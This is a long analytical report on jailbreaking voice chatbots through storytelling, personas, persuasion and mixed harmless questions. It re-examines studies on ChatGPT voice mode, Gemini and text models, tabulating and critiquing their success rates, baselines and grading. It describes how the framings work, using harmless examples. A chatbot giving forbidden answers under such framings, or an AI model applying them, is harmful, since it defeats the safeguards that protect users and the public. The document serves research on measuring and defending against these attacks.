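# Voice-mode jailbreaks of multimodal chatbots: storytelling and persona framing

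## How voice chatbots work and what a jailbreak is

A voice chatbot is a computer program that a person talks to and that answers aloud. It uses one or more language models, which their developers train to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime. The wording of a request affects whether the model refuses it. A model that refuses a bare question will sometimes answer it if the question is placed inside a story or put to a character the model is playing. Researchers call an input designed to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give a jailbreak. Speech complicates matters because a spoken request also has pitch, pace and warmth, and because products differ in how they pass speech to the model.

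A harmless case from September 2024 has most of the elements of a voice-mode jailbreak. OpenAI had just rolled out Advanced Voice Mode, a new way to talk to its chatbot ChatGPT, and a leaked copy of the mode's instructions prohibited singing and humming. AJ Smith, an AI architect at S&P Global, got it to sing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" with him anyway. He proposed a game in which he would play four common pop chords and ChatGPT would call out songs that fit them for him to sing. According to Futurism's account of Smith's interview with Ars Technica, the chatbot at first only shouted the words along with him, but began to sing after some back and forth.

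The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's published account of the model's testing and safeguards, lists the ban on singing among the company's measures against copyrighted content. OpenAI told the model not to sing at all during an earlier limited trial, and built filters to detect and block music in its output. A month after the duet, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent* (2024) that the mode might still refuse to sing unless the user jailbroke it. The ban therefore held some of the time, but a user got around it at least once with a game.

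The game's own contribution is less clear. Smith did not report asking for a song outright with the same chords and the same patience, so the music or the length of the exchange might partly explain the shift from shouting to singing. The ban was also a written instruction about a trivial matter, so its failure is weak evidence of how the same product would treat a request for something dangerous.

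### Jailbreaks, access and success rates

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its developer's policy tells it to refuse. An odd conversation is not a jailbreak if no policy forbids the answer. If the model gives a forbidden answer to an ordinary question, its safeguards have failed, but nobody has jailbroken it. Smith's game is a borderline case, since he may have wanted a game more than a song. Asking the forbidden question directly, with no framing, is a plain request rather than a jailbreak, and it provides the baseline for measuring what a framing adds.

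Someone who talks to ChatGPT through a phone app has black-box access: they can send inputs and receive outputs, but they cannot inspect or alter the model. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same capability in its glossary as *query access*. White-box access means having the model's internal numbers, which lets an attacker calculate what change to an input would shift the answer. Storytelling matters for products on sale largely because it needs only black-box access and no technical skill. Black-box access also limits what researchers can learn. When a commercial chatbot declines a spoken request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model itself, a written instruction, or a separate filter.

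The usual measure is the success rate:

success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to sing in 20 separate conversations and it sings in 2 of them, a rate of 10%. When the tester makes the request part of a guessing game, it sings in 9 of 20, or 45%. The game raised the rate by 35 percentage points, so reporting only the 45% would overstate its effect. Someone also has to decide whether a hummed bar or a line spoken in rhythm counts as singing, and this kind of decision is harder for harmful requests. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, an early test of ChatGPT's voice mode by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), two of the researchers labeled every response by hand, while other work uses a language model as the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which attack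 is stronger, or which system is safer, rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

### One sentence through three kinds of system

Developers can put safeguards in several places. Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model has learned language from a large body of text, developers train it further to decline forbidden requests. The model then tends to refuse them, but unfamiliar wording can make refusal less likely. A transcript filter is a separate program that checks the user's words as text and flags those in banned categories. An output filter checks the model's reply, either as text or as sound.

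A story does not affect all of these safeguards equally. It changes the wording of the request, so it can affect both the refusal training and an input filter. An output filter checks the reply, so it can still catch forbidden instructions however the user framed the question, unless the reply also disguises them as fiction well enough that the filter misses them.

Now take a user who laughs as she says, "Go on, sing the next line with me," while a chord rings out behind her.

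In a cascaded system, a speech-recognition model first turns the sound into text. If the recogniser gets the words right, the text contains all eight of them, but not the laugh, the chord or the speed of her speech. A transcript filter can check exactly the text that the language model is about to receive. The language model then writes a reply, and its refusal training applies as though she had typed the words. An output filter can check the reply and withhold all of it before a third model speaks it. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way, and *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the drawbacks as information lost between models and slow, stilted answers. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) name tone and pacing among the cues that such systems ignored. A soothing voice can therefore help a jailbreak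 in a cascaded system only by changing what the recogniser writes down.

An end-to-end audio model takes in the sound itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, handles text, images and sound in a single neural network, so the network that composes the reply also receives the laugh and the chord, and the reply can include a melody. Refusal training now has to work for sounds as well as words. The filters around the model still worked mostly on text. OpenAI says it transcribes both the user's speech and the model's, runs its existing moderation classifier on the transcripts, and blocks the output in certain high-severity categories. In the example, the model receives the laugh, but the transcript filter receives only the eight words and misses anything conveyed by the voice alone. OpenAI also added checks on the sound of the output. Besides the music filter, a classifier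 compares the speaking voice with the approved preset voices while the audio streams out, and blocks the audio if they do not match.

Filters of every kind also block some harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation of GPT-4o's voice output might refuse too much when the conversation was not in English. The share of harmless requests that a system wrongly refuses is its benign refusal rate. A low jailbreak success rate means little without this figure, because a chatbot that refused every request would have a jailbreak success rate of zero.

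Cascades and GPT-4o-style models both take turns with the user. A small program called a turn detector waits for silence and then lets the model reply. This makes long stories harder to tell by voice, because a pause for breath can trigger a reply before the user reaches the question.

A full-duplex model removes the wait by listening and speaking at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, likens this to a telephone call rather than a walkie-talkie exchange. The French laboratory Kyutai released an early full-duplex model, Moshi, in 2024. OpenAI followed with GPT-Live in July 2026 and made it the default in ChatGPT Voice. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It receives our user's laugh and chord, and it also picks up whether she talks over the reply and where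 she hesitates. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source full-duplex models and found that speaking at certain moments raised the rate of harmful answers in some models and lowered it in another.

GPT-Live also hands harder questions to a second model while it keeps talking. In the version for outside developers, described in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the second model is a text model, and the company's sample code passes it the conversation's context in a written prompt. A delegated question is therefore much like one in a cascade. The laugh presumably doesn't reach the second model unless the voice model describes it in words. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) points out that the answer reflects the second model's safety training.

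Safety checks are harder to run on a conversation that isn't divided into turns. OpenAI's system checks inputs and outputs as the conversation unfolds, and it can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. But by the time it interrupts a reply, the listener has already heard the beginning. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of the safety system still need separate user and assistant messages, so a server reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing. The text of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more speech arrives. Finalizing the message too early fragments the record, but waiting delays everything that depends on the transcript. Uberti and Malkani present this as an engineering compromise and report no jailbreak that exploits it.

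These designs overlap. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats full-duplex as "a functional property rather than a single architecture", and *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) describes cascades in which a language model emits control signals to wait, respond or interrupt. Testers also can't tell from a model's name alone which design they reached. When GPT-Live came out, OpenAI kept the older Standard and Advanced modes available, and its demonstrations used the text model GPT-5.5 Instant both inside the old cascade and behind GPT-Live.

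### Whether models use the tone they receive

End-to-end models receive the speaker's tone, but two studies suggest that many of them make little use of it, so a pleading or commanding voice may not sway them.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, starts from a quantity that he calls the acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some task. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between A and Y, or how much knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. If the surplus is close to zero, as when the task is to sort news stories by topic, the transcript holds nearly everything useful. Billa hypothesises that an end-to-end model should then behave like a cascade built on the same language model. To test this, he paired the speech recogniser Whisper with the language model inside each of three open audio models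 and compared each cascade's answers with the audio model's, item by item. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Models labelled "end-to-end" evidently vary widely in behaviour. Ultravox's agreement with its matching cascade on news topics reached a kappa of 0.93, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio was more independent, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a film review was positive. On spotting sarcasm, where tone ought to help, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1% against 60.0% for the stronger of Billa's general-purpose cascades, but Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio scored below that cascade.

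In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied this question by testing how well models recognise emotion. In one condition, actors spoke neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones, and the models had to name the emotion from the sound alone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 34.9% of the time, a real but small improvement on the 12.5% expected from uniform guessing. With wordless laughs and sighs, every model scored below the 32.6% it would have got by always naming the most common emotion.

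Both studies tested models older than those now in ChatGPT, and neither measured refusals. Billa's surplus concerns information that helps a model answer correctly, but a tone of voice could carry no such information and still lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Only experiments that keep the words fixed and vary the voice can show whether this happens.

### Three things called "persona"

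Work on jailbreaks uses "persona" and "humanising" for several things that ought to stay apart.

An assigned role is a character that the user tells the model to play. Willison asked ChatGPT's voice mode to pretend to be a California brown pelican with a very thick Russian accent that spoke only Spanish, and it did. A role often comes with a fictional framing, which is a story, game or screenplay around the request, but either can occur alone. Willison's pelican role had no plot, and Smith's guessing game didn't require an invented character.

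In humanising framing, the user treats the model as someone they can flatter, shame or move to pity, without giving it a character to play. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT that a song would cheer up a sick friend.

A transcript doesn't record the speaker's delivery style. For example, the sentence "Go on, sing the next line with me" has the same transcript whether the speaker says it as a plea, an order or a joke.

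Shen and colleagues' method combines a role, a fictional story and an appeal to a humanlike listener. They describe it as one that "humanizes" GPT-4o and persuades it through fictional storytelling, with a setting, a character and a plot. The model is the story's reader and is also given the character's part. If such a prompt succeeds, the overall success rate cannot show which of the three elements was responsible. Shen and colleagues did not vary delivery style. They played their prompts in a synthetic voice, and when they tried plain requests in three such voices, the success rates were identical. That comparison concerns the apparent identity of the speaker more than the style of delivery.

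Roles and humanising appeals consist of words, which reach the language model in all three designs. Experiments with typed text are therefore direct evidence about cascades and at least suggestive about the other two designs. Delivery style can affect a model only if the model receives sound. To test whether a warm voice weakens refusals, a researcher can play the same recordings to an end-to-end model and to a cascade built on the same language model. If both comply equally often, the warmth is probably not the cause.

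Some researchers also attack the sound signal itself, for example by adding noise calculated to make a model misread its input. The noise is sometimes too faint for a person to notice. OpenAI lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the things its testers tried on GPT-Live. This report covers what an ordinary speaker can do with a story, a role, an appeal or a tone of voice, so it leaves out attacks of this kind.

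## Tests by hand on commercial voice chatbots

In May 2024, within weeks of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o, Shen and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, spent ten days trying to get ChatGPT's voice mode to break its rules. They reported that their story-based method, VoiceJailbreak, raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 77.8%. The 3.3% baseline came from older text jailbreaks read aloud by a computer. Asking the chatbot directly produced forbidden answers more often than that. Shen and colleagues believed they were testing an end-to-end audio model, but OpenAI's announcements from that summer make this very unlikely.

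### Thirty questions and a phone

At the time, OpenAI offered voice mode only in its app, so the researchers had to run every test by hand. They wrote each prompt as text, converted it to synthetic speech so that a human speaker's voice wouldn't influence the results, and played it from a laptop to a phone about 10 centimetres away. They kept the room quiet and the volume constant. They used two set-ups, each with its own account, and held about 1,000 conversations in all. They say they examined only three story prompts because the testing was manual. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

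The testers drew 30 questions at random from a larger collection, five in each of six categories: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. The questions vary widely in seriousness. Some are about weapons or political violence, while others are about how to remove a watermark from an image or where to find adult websites.

The two researchers who graded the responses decided only whether each one answered the forbidden question, and they discussed doubtful cases. This standard is lenient, because a vague answer counts the same as one that would really help a criminal. One published example of a success, a response to a request about robbery, reads much like the outline of a heist film, with a team of specialists and a getaway driver. Shen and colleagues say that stories drew out more detailed steps than direct questions, but they base this on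 examples and did not score the detail. They also don't report how often the two graders agreed before discussing a case. The graders could usually tell which kind of prompt had produced a response, since an answer set in a game is easy to recognise.

The published tables cover about 510 attempts. Shen and colleagues may have run each attempt once on each account, which would bring the total close to 1,000, but they don't explain how they combined the two accounts' results. Where a table covers a single prompt, every category's rate is a multiple of 20%, so the table counts each question only as answered or not.

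### Setting, character and plot

Shen and colleagues borrowed their terms from advice on writing fiction. The setting is an invented world, such as a game, with a rule that everything in it is imaginary and harmless. The character is the role the chatbot plays. The plot is just the forbidden question turned into an instruction.

OpenAI's ban on singing is a harmless example. For the setting, a user might describe a radio play about a seaside talent contest and add that nobody in it is real. The user might then cast ChatGPT as a nervous contestant for the character. The plot would be a single line telling the contestant to sing the second verse.

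The user delivers this in two turns, first the setting and the character, then the instruction. In the conversations that Shen and colleagues printed, the chatbot responded to the first turn by accepting the game and asking what should happen next. Its agreement is then part of the conversation that the language model responds to, which may make a refusal less likely.

The researchers wrote three stories, based on a game, a film screenplay and a fairy-tale world. The chatbot is a character in the game and the fairy tale, while in the screenplay it is closer to a writer's assistant. It gave forbidden answers to 22 of the 30 questions with the game and to 24 with each of the other two stories, so this difference in role had no visible effect.

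### The choice of baseline

The published rates convert directly into counts.

| Category | Plain requests | Spoken text jailbreaks | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 12 of 15 |
| Hate speech | 2 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 12 of 15 |
| Physical harm | 2 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 12 of 15 |
| Fraud | 1 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 15 |
| Pornography | 2 of 5 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 15 |
| Privacy violations | 0 of 5 | 0 of 25 | 13 of 15 |
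| All | 7 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 70 of 90 |

Voice mode gave a forbidden answer to 7 of 30 plain requests (23%) but to only 5 of 150 spoken text jailbreaks (3%), so wrapping a question in one of these jailbreaks made an answer less likely. The headline rise from 0.033 to 0.778 uses the lower jailbreak rate as its baseline. Measured from plain requests, the stories raised the success rate from 0.233 to 0.778. That is a rise of 54 percentage points instead of 74, and a little over three times the baseline rate instead of 23 times.

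A threefold increase is still a large effect, and its size varied by topic. Voice mode answered none of the ten plain requests about illegal activity and privacy, but it answered 25 of 30 attempts when the researchers put the same requests into stories. For pornography, the rate rose only slightly, from 2 of 5 to 7 of 15. The 90 story attempts used the same 30 questions three times each, so they provide less information than 90 different questions would, and the confidence intervals are wide.

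### Why the old jailbreaks failed aloud

Shen and colleagues took the five most effective prompts from an earlier collection of text jailbreaks found in circulation. These had worked well on the text versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they averaged 422 words, compared with 25 for a story prompt. The synthetic voice took 171 seconds to read one aloud and eight seconds to read a story. The old prompts scored 12.4 on the Coleman–Liau index, which roughly estimates the US school grade needed to follow a text, and the stories scored 5.3.

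Some attempts failed because three minutes of speech contain many pauses that could trigger an early reply. In one conversation, the chatbot replied right after the invitation to play a game and missed the forbidden question. The attempt counts as a failed jailbreak even though the model did not refuse anything. OpenAI built GPT-Live without a turn detector, which removes this obstacle.

More often, the chatbot gave a short, flat refusal, even when Shen and colleagues replaced the forbidden question with "What is the result of 1 + 1?" The sum is harmless, so some part of the system must have been reacting to the text around it. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard that recognises known jailbreaks by their wording or meaning. OpenAI might equally have trained the model itself to refuse them.

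The 3% is thus a poor baseline for the effect of a story. It depends partly on how voice mode handled pauses and partly on how familiar those five prompts had become, and Shen and colleagues don't say how many of the 145 failures were due to each. The refusals are also a reason for caution about the 78%. Shen and colleagues tested their stories when they were new, and a new story can get past a safeguard that detects old wording but may stop doing so once researchers publish it.

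The tests did not include harmless requests in the same stories, so they give no refusal rate for benign fiction. How often voice mode refused innocent games at the time remains unknown.

### Taking the story apart

Shen and colleagues tested which parts of the story mattered by removing them from the game prompt and repeating the 30 questions, a procedure called ablation. In the table below, "world" means the invented setting and "rule" means the statement that nothing in it is real or harmful. Each category has five questions.

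| Prompt | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Physical harm | Fraud | Pornography | Privacy violations | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| World and rule, no character | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| World and character, no rule | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Full story | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 22 |

The instruction alone drew nine answers, two more than the plain questions. The increase came in hate speech, where the rewording sometimes changed the meaning as well as the grammar. Two requests for suggestions became milder requests to describe a type of content. Elsewhere, the rewording added an innocent reason for asking to a question about tax. Turning the questions into instructions was supposed to be neutral, but it introduced some framing.

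Adding the world and the rule brought the total to 14, and adding the character brought it to 22. The story reached 16 without the rule, so the character added eight answers and the rule added six. With only 30 questions, that difference is too small to be reliable. Shen and colleagues conclude that "all three key elements are indispensable", which goes too far because stories missing either the character or the rule still did better than the bare instruction. They never tested a character without an invented world, so the ablation doesn't measure the effect of a role by itself.

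The story also didn't help in two categories. The pornography count stayed at two whatever the researchers removed, and in hate speech the full story did no better than the instruction alone. All 13 extra answers came from the other four categories, with four each from illegal activity and fraud. The fairy tale, which had no criminal in it, did just as well on illegal activity as the game, in which the chatbot played a hacker, so the gain there may not depend on a criminal character.

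Telling the game story in one turn reduced the number of answers from 22 to 18. The four lost answers were all in fraud, pornography or privacy. The plain requests also took one turn, so the fairest comparison is probably between their 7 answers and these 18, a rise from 23% to 60%.

The game story also drew 22 answers out of 30 in Chinese, compared with 9 for plain requests. Its success therefore didn't depend on a quirk of the English wording. But large models handle Chinese well, so this result is weak evidence about languages that speech recognisers often get wrong.

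Shen and colleagues also tried refinements from fiction writing, such as telling events in the third person, giving a misleading purpose for a request, and leading up to a request with a related question. They published a rate only for the lead-in, which raised the pornography count from two of five questions to three. They describe such a lead-in as a question that the model can answer, but the one in their printed example, which asked for factual information about a type of adult content, was itself among the 30 forbidden questions. Some of the forbidden questions therefore evidently needed no jailbreak.

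The game story made refusals less common, but the chatbot still curtly refused a request for a chemical weapon, even after agreeing to play and asking for its objective. Within the game, it answered the other four physical-harm questions, which concerned weapons, killing and political violence.

### The claim about humanising

Shen and colleagues got the idea of humanising GPT-4o from its lively conversation, but their ablation doesn't test that idea. The closest test is the version without a character, which removes an assigned role but doesn't change how the user addresses the chatbot. In every version of the story, the user invites the chatbot to join in the make-believe and never flatters it, shames it or asks for its pity.

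Testing the effect of humanising would require using it without a story, then comparing the result with a plain request and with a story that makes no appeal to ChatGPT's feelings. Shen and colleagues did not make this comparison. When they discuss earlier work in text, they also group experiments on assigned personalities with experiments on persuasion, as attacks that treat models as "highly humanized entities".

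A simpler explanation for the counts is that a language model given the opening of a game tends to continue it, and a model playing a hacker has to supply what a hacker would say. This explanation doesn't require that the model can be persuaded. It is also unproven, but the ablation supports it at least as well as it supports persuasion.

### Which system Shen and colleagues tested

Shen and colleagues assumed that selecting GPT-4o in the app let them speak to the model directly. At the time, it did not.

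In *Hello GPT‑4o*, its announcement of 13 May 2024, OpenAI said it was releasing only text and image inputs and text outputs. A new voice mode built on GPT-4o would reach some paying subscribers as an early trial "in the coming weeks". But the app already had a voice mode that worked when a user selected GPT-4o, which misled many people into thinking they had the new one. Two days after the announcement, Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that the app still ran a cascade, with Whisper as the speech recogniser, GPT-4o as the text model and tts-1 as the voice. OpenAI's next update to its iPhone app, on 16 May, added a notice that a new voice mode was coming soon.

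OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), posted on 19 May and updated on 22 May, still described the new mode as forthcoming. On 25 June, 9to5Google (2024) reported a delay of at least a month, even for the small trial group. OpenAI began the rollout on 30 July. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* noted that a single model had replaced the earlier three, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the mode was due to reach all Plus subscribers in the autumn.

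Shen and colleagues finished their tests in May, using the official app and a Plus subscription. OpenAI had given some outside safety testers early access to GPT-4o, but the researchers don't claim to have been among them. They almost certainly tested a cascaded system, with GPT-4o as the text model between transcription and speech synthesis. Their identical success rates in three synthetic voices fit this, because accurate transcription would produce the same text each time. That alone would be weak evidence, since an end-to-end model might also respond the same way to different voices.

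The researchers made their recordings with tts-1, the same speech model that produced ChatGPT's spoken answers. Each prompt therefore went from text to speech and back to text before GPT-4o received it.

The 70 successes therefore show only that short stories got a widely used text model to answer questions that it usually refused, and that the stories still worked after being spoken and transcribed. They don't show that a model that processes audio directly is vulnerable to the same method, or support Shen and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o's voice mode "presents a new attack surface". Shen and colleagues don't report typing the same stories into ChatGPT, which would have tested that claim, and the text results they cite come from different prompts on older models. If typing had also produced about 70 successes, that would have suggested that speech didn't help the attack and only caused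 trouble with long prompts.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025), a study of attacks on end-to-end models, gives an example from the commercial model GPT-4o-Audio. A user asks how many stars the solar system has while an attacker plays a hostile instruction. The model ignored the unaltered instruction and answered the question, but it obeyed the instruction after the attacker altered the sound. This attack uses signal tampering, not storytelling, but it shows why results from cascades don't automatically carry over to end-to-end models, or the reverse.

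### Stories and mixed questions put to Gemini

In early 2025, another group of researchers tried similar stories on Google's Gemini and added a technique they called the Flanking Attack, which places a forbidden question among everyday ones. To get around the singing ban, for example, a user might set up the radio play and then ask for a cake recipe, the contestant's second verse and the steps for washing one's hands. The researchers thought the harmless questions would make the forbidden one seem less risky.

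They took the setting, character and plot from VoiceJailbreak, along with much of the wording of its game. They first set up the fiction in text, then asked the questions by voice. After about 100 trials by hand, they collected answers in bulk through Gemini's API, which lets other programs send it requests. They report 2,100 prompts across seven categories from Google's usage policy, but these are based on a list of only about 20 questions, and one category has just one question.

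With everything included, the average success rate was 81%. It fell to 57% without the everyday questions, and to 28% when the researchers also removed what they call the text prompt. They report 12% for the forbidden instruction alone, but their rates for the seven categories average about 6%. They report no rate for plain questions.

The drop from 81% to 57% suggests that everyday questions helped when mixed into a story. The researchers didn't test them without one. The drop from 57% to 28% is harder to interpret because they define the text prompt as the setting, the character and a rule that the scene is only a simulation, yet the version without it still has a setting and a character. Removing the prompt might have removed the rule, the typed introduction or some other guidance to the model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of how it was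 delivered.

The grading is a bigger weakness. The researchers gave Gemini a file of its own answers and asked it to decide which ones broke Google's policy. In one printed example, Gemini sorted 50 answers to a request about robbery and reported 37 violations and 13 acceptable answers, but it listed only 12 acceptable ones and left answer number 9 out of both groups. In another, it flagged 49 of 50 answers to a request about disabling safety filters, partly because some of them suggested exploiting a game's rules or creating glitches in it. One answer that the researchers present as a success turned a request about fraud into an extended joke about a criminal bakery, though it also mentioned real techniques. Counting answers like these as violations could account for a good part of the 81%, but measuring how much would require a human check of the full set.

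For these reasons, the 81% doesn't show that Gemini was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, whose answers two people graded. The more useful result is that adding framing again raised the rate at which the judge found forbidden answers, this time on another company's model. The researchers tested only English, and they have no evidence about delivery style because they did not vary pitch, tone or speaking speed.

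One attempt through the API returned no text, only an error with safety ratings that a phone app would hide. The ratings listed the probability of dangerous content as "medium". That block evidently came from a filter with its own categories. Other refusals were ordinary sentences explaining why Gemini wouldn't help.

The printed examples also include the same request in the same game, refused once and answered in detail once. A single attempt per question can miss this variation. If ChatGPT's voice mode varied as much in May 2024, repeating Shen and colleagues' 30 questions with the same prompts could have changed several of their counts.

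## Experiments on persuasion and role-play in text

Shen and colleagues' stories combined a role, a fiction and an invitation to play along, and 30 questions asked by hand were too few to separate their effects. Typed experiments are much easier to run because a program can send a model thousands of prompts that differ by a single phrase, and the results carry over fairly directly to cascaded voice systems. These experiments show that social cues in a prompt can change how often a model complies, but the reasons are less clear. The reported compliance rates also depend heavily on how many attempts the researchers allowed and what they used as a baseline.

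### Compliant characters

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, told models to adopt a persona willing to comply with a harmful request. They listed 43 kinds of content that developers' policies forbid. For each kind, GPT-4 wrote one question, five personas willing to answer it, and three prompts for each persona. The researchers ran every prompt three times and counted all the answers, which gave 1,935 per model. As a baseline, they asked each question 20 times with no persona.

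| Model | Harmful answers without a role | Harmful answers with a role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

GPT-4 also judged the answers. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 of them by hand and found that GPT-4 had missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates of harmful answers with a role were probably higher.

Many of the questions behind GPT-4's 185-fold increase were innocuous, because GPT-4's own safeguards stopped it from writing explicit ones. One question asked the model to describe the roles of men and women in society. A model has no reason to refuse this and gives an ordinary answer without a persona, but GPT-4 gave a sexist answer in character. The 0.23% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 failed to refuse forbidden requests, and many of the successes aren't jailbreaks in the strict sense, since the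 plain question was allowed and the harm came from the character.

The results by category fit this reading. Averaged over the three models, the success rate was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 81% for promoting sexism, but 10% for spreading malware and 3% for encouraging theft. A description of a bigoted character implies the character's opinions, but a description of a criminal doesn't supply working instructions for a crime. Shah and colleagues did get detailed criminal instructions when a person edited the prompts and continued the conversation, but they present these as examples and give no success rate.

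The researchers put the role in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, which someone using a phone app can't edit. Claude 2 had no system prompt, so the researchers put the role in an ordinary user message, and Claude 2 still had the highest rate of the three.

### Forty ways to persuade

Two months later, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tested whether they could persuade a model as they would a human listener, without using role-play. In their view, assigning a role still treats the model as something that follows instructions. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, expert endorsement, compliments, emotional appeals, threats and lies about who is asking. They then trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain request using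 any technique they named.

In their first experiment, researchers sent 33,600 rewritten requests to GPT-3.5, which had blocked the plain versions. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats generally did poorly. The ranking changed with the topic. Negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unauthorised legal advice, while the opposite was true of logical appeals.

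The commonly quoted success rate of over 92% comes from a second experiment with 50 harmful requests. A trial went through the 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until one worked. Three trials therefore allowed up to 120 prompts per request, and ten allowed up to 400.

| Model | Requests answered within 3 trials | Within 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
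| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 1 and Claude 2 | 0% | not tabulated |

If each prompt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at just 1%, at least one of 400 prompts would work 98% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real prompts aren't independent and some requests are far easier than others, but it shows why the 92% can't be compared directly with Shah and colleagues' 42%, which is a rate per answer. A voice-mode user is also unlikely to read 400 prompts aloud. However, Zeng and colleagues used a strict standard for success, counting an answer only if a judge model gave it the top score on a five-point scale of harmfulness.

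Rewriting can also soften a request. In one printed example, a demand for instructions about explosives became a request for a general account of the chemistry, with a paragraph about how terrible such devices are. GPT-4 might have responded to the milder question as much as to the emotion. Zeng and colleagues tried a defence in which another model reduced each prompt to its core request before GPT-4 received it, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 2%. GPT-4 evidently refused most of these requests once the framing was gone, but the summary removed both the softening and the persuasion. Summarizing the prompts also lowered GPT-4's score on a general test of helpfulness from 8.97 to 6.65. A system prompt telling GPT-4 that it isn't easily persuaded barely reduced helpfulness and lowered the success rate to 38%.

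Both studies tested Claude 2. Under Shah and colleagues' roles, 61% of its answers were harmful, while Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts never succeeded. The studies used different questions and judges, so the size of the gap is not meaningful. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that role-play and persuasion exploit a single weakness, and Zeng and colleagues note that Claude models were vulnerable to elaborate fictional set-ups.

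### Call me a jerk

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) compared each persuasive prompt with a near-identical one that lacked the persuasion, which neither of the other two studies did. The researchers tested the seven principles of persuasion from *Influence*, a book by one of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini two requests that it often declines, one to call the user a jerk and the other to explain how to make a regulated drug, a local anaesthetic.

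For each persuasion principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt matched on length, tone and context. Two requests, seven principles and two prompt versions made 28 combinations, and they ran 1,000 conversations for each. A judge model then decided whether GPT-4o mini had done what the user asked. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which GPT-4o mini complied, first with the control prompt and then with the prompt that used the principle.

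| Principle | What the insult prompt changed | Insult | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer, instead of a man who knows nothing about AI, said the model would help | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 |
| Commitment | The user asked for a milder insult first | 18.8 → 100.0 | 0.7 → 100.0 |
| Liking | The user praised the model instead of humans | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 |
| Reciprocity | The user claimed to have spent a lot of time, instead of a little, helping the model | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 |
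| Scarcity | The model had 60 seconds to help instead of unlimited time | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 |
| Social proof | 92% of other models had complied, instead of 8% | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 |
| Unity | The user said the model felt like family | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 |
| All | | 28.1 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 76.5 |

Across both requests, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. The increase was statistically significant in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was praising the model in the drug request, which GPT-4o mini already answered almost every time.

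That exception is odd. GPT-4o mini answered the plain drug request, the control for commitment, in 0.7% of conversations. It answered the control for liking, which put the same question after small talk and praise for humanity in general, in 99.9%. Neither prompt was meant to be persuasive, yet the gap between them is as large as the biggest effect of any persuasion principle. The model was evidently very sensitive to wording, whether or not the wording was persuasive in Cialdini's sense.

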